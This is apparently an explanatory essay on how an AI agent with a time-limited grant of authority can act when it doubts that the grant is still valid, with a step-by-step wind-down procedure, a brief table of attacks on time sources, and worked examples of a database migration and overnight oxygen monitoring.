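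The older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) has a rule for emergencies. If something unforeseen happens that the instructions don't cover, and the agent can't reach the principal, the agent may do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss. This supports a limited power to leave things safe. The rule applies only if the two sides haven't agreed otherwise, so an issuer has good reason to state what the agent may do.

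### An order of steps

An agent that can't tell whether its authority has lapsed could take these steps:

1. Suspend every irreversible action and get a fresh, authenticated time.
2. If that fails, ask the issuer to renew the authority.
3. While waiting, do only work that is reversible and that the original grant already permitted.
4. If no answer comes within a set period, put the task into a safe state.
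5. Stop, and report what happened.

The agent checks the time before requesting renewal because the check takes about a second and doesn't disturb anyone. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI warns that constant requests for trivial confirmations could teach users to approve everything automatically. If a program handles renewals for the issuer, the agent can check the time and request renewal at the same time. Once the agent has a signed renewal containing its nonce, it no longer needs to know whether the old authority had lapsed.

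An agent that is about to stop can't count on undoing its own work later, so a hotel reservation with free cancellation is reversible only if someone else knows about it and can cancel it in time. A seat that the airline holds for two hours and then releases is safer, because the hold ends even if nobody acts.

If the authority has lapsed, anything the agent does in steps 3 and 4 is a late action. The issuer therefore has to permit those steps in advance, by granting a small, separate authority to wind down. Its limit should be a duration, such as ten minutes from when the doubt began, because the agent doesn't know the date.

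But the issuer can't assume that the agent will wind down soon after the deadline. An agent that resumes after a month-long pause will start these steps a month late, and by then someone may have finished the task by hand. Before changing anything, the agent must check whether the system is still as the agent left it, and make no changes if it isn't.

The report in step 5 should give both the agent's best guess of the time and the evidence about it. "Last authenticated time 20:10, machine then paused for an unknown period" is more useful than "stopped at 20:13". The report should also list completed actions and explain how to reverse them, which OpenAI recommends as preparation for an abrupt shutdown.

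These steps cope better with some faults than with others:

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker blocks the time servers but not the issuer | The issuer renews the authority or refuses |
| Attacker blocks both | The agent winds down, and the attacker causes a delay |
| Attacker forges a renewal | The agent rejects it if it checks the signature and nonce |
| Machine pauses repeatedly | Each pause starts a new wind-down, unless the issuer allows only one per grant |
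| Clock is slow but nothing contradicts it | The agent has no doubt and acts late |

The last fault is the most serious because the agent can't notice an error that none of its evidence reveals, so it never begins the steps. The host program should therefore automatically treat the time as unknown after every pause or restart, and whenever the last authenticated reading is older than a set limit.

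### A data migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move ten million customer records to a new database and gives it authority until 23:00. The agent will copy the records, briefly freeze changes to the old database while it copies the latest updates, switch the company's applications to the new one, and finally delete the old one.

The agent gets an authenticated time at 20:10. After it has copied six million records, its machine pauses for an unknown period. When the machine resumes, the agent knows only that the time is later than 20:10. A new firewall rule blocks the time servers, so the agent messages the engineer on call, who can renew its authority.

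While it waits, the agent keeps copying. The old database remains complete and in use, and the engineer can delete the copies, so the copying can be undone as long as the company still controls the new database. If the company's contract with the new hosting company also ended at 23:00, it could not be sure of recalling records sent after that time, and the agent should stop copying at once.

After ten minutes without a reply, the agent finishes the current batch, notes the last record it copied, sends its report and stops. The company loses some time but no data.

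The safe state would be different if the doubt arose at a later stage:

| Stage | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Copying | Old database in use, partial copy kept |
| Changes frozen | Old database accepts changes again |
| Applications switched | New database in use, old one kept |
| Deletion about to start | New database in use, old one kept |

Going back to the old database after the switch would lose any orders placed since, so the agent should leave the new one running. The worst moment to stop is halfway through the switch, when some applications write to one database and some to the other. The agent should therefore get a fresh time reading before it freezes anything, and begin only if its authority will last long enough to complete both the freeze and the switch. It can also rehearse the switch and make a backup beforehand, both precautions OpenAI lists for irreversible steps.

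An agent that is unsure whether its authority has lapsed should not delete the old database. If keeping the database for another month costs $300 and losing it could cost $2 million, keeping it is cheaper on average whenever the chance that deletion causes that loss is above 0.015%.

### Monitoring a patient overnight

In the other case, a clinic lets an agent monitor the blood oxygen of a patient at home. The agent can alert a nurse and adjust the flow of an oxygen machine within limits. Its authority ends at 08:00 unless a clinician renews it. During the night the agent's computer restarts with an unreliable clock, and it can't reach a time server.

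If the agent wrongly stops sending alerts, the patient could die. If it sends one after its authority has lapsed, a nurse may have to answer an unnecessary call. With `V` = 1,000 and `H` = 1, the threshold is 99.9%, so the agent should keep sending alerts even if its authority has almost certainly lapsed.

Adjusting the oxygen is different, because a wrong change and a missed change can both do serious harm. A clinician may also have altered the prescription at 08:00. As soon as the agent doubts its authority, it should stop making adjustments and leave the machine at a setting that the clinician chose in advance for this situation. If someone has changed the setting since the agent's last adjustment, the agent should leave it as it is.

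The agent also cannot keep monitoring indefinitely, because the patient may have withdrawn from the programme. Reading their medical data for an extra hour does little harm, but doing so for a month without authorisation is a serious breach of privacy. The clinic should set a limit of, say, two hours, during which the agent keeps trying to hand over to a nurse.

If nobody takes over, the agent sounds an alarm in the home to warn the patient that its monitoring is ending. The device's ordinary low-oxygen alarm should stay active after that. It is a simple program with no lease, so an attacker who blocks the time signal can trigger phone calls to a nurse but can't leave the patient without any protection.

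### What the issuer should have specified

In both cases, the agent depends on choices that it shouldn't make itself. The issuer could record them with the grant, in the same record as the expiry time:

| To specify | Data migration | Patient monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 23:00 UTC, with date | 08:00, with date and time zone |
| When doubt begins | After any pause or restart | After any pause or restart, or if clocks disagree |
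| Allowed while in doubt | Copy and check records | Read data, send alerts |
| Suspended while in doubt | Freeze, switch, delete | Adjust oxygen |
| Safe state | Depends on the stage | Clinician's chosen setting, device alarm on |
| Limit on winding down | 10 minutes | 2 hours, or until a nurse takes over |
| Who can renew | Engineer on call, then database owner | Clinician on duty, then a named deputy |

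The entry for who can renew the agent's authority should include a second person, since many early stops happen only because the issuer is asleep. It should list only people with the power to renew, not everyone who might answer the agent's message. The nurse who takes over the monitoring, for example, may have no power to extend the agent's authority over the oxygen machine.

The issuer can test the record before relying on it. In a trial run, it can pause the agent's machine at each stage, block its time servers and leave its messages unanswered. In the migration, a pause halfway through the switch would quickly show whether the agent had checked that it had enough time to finish.
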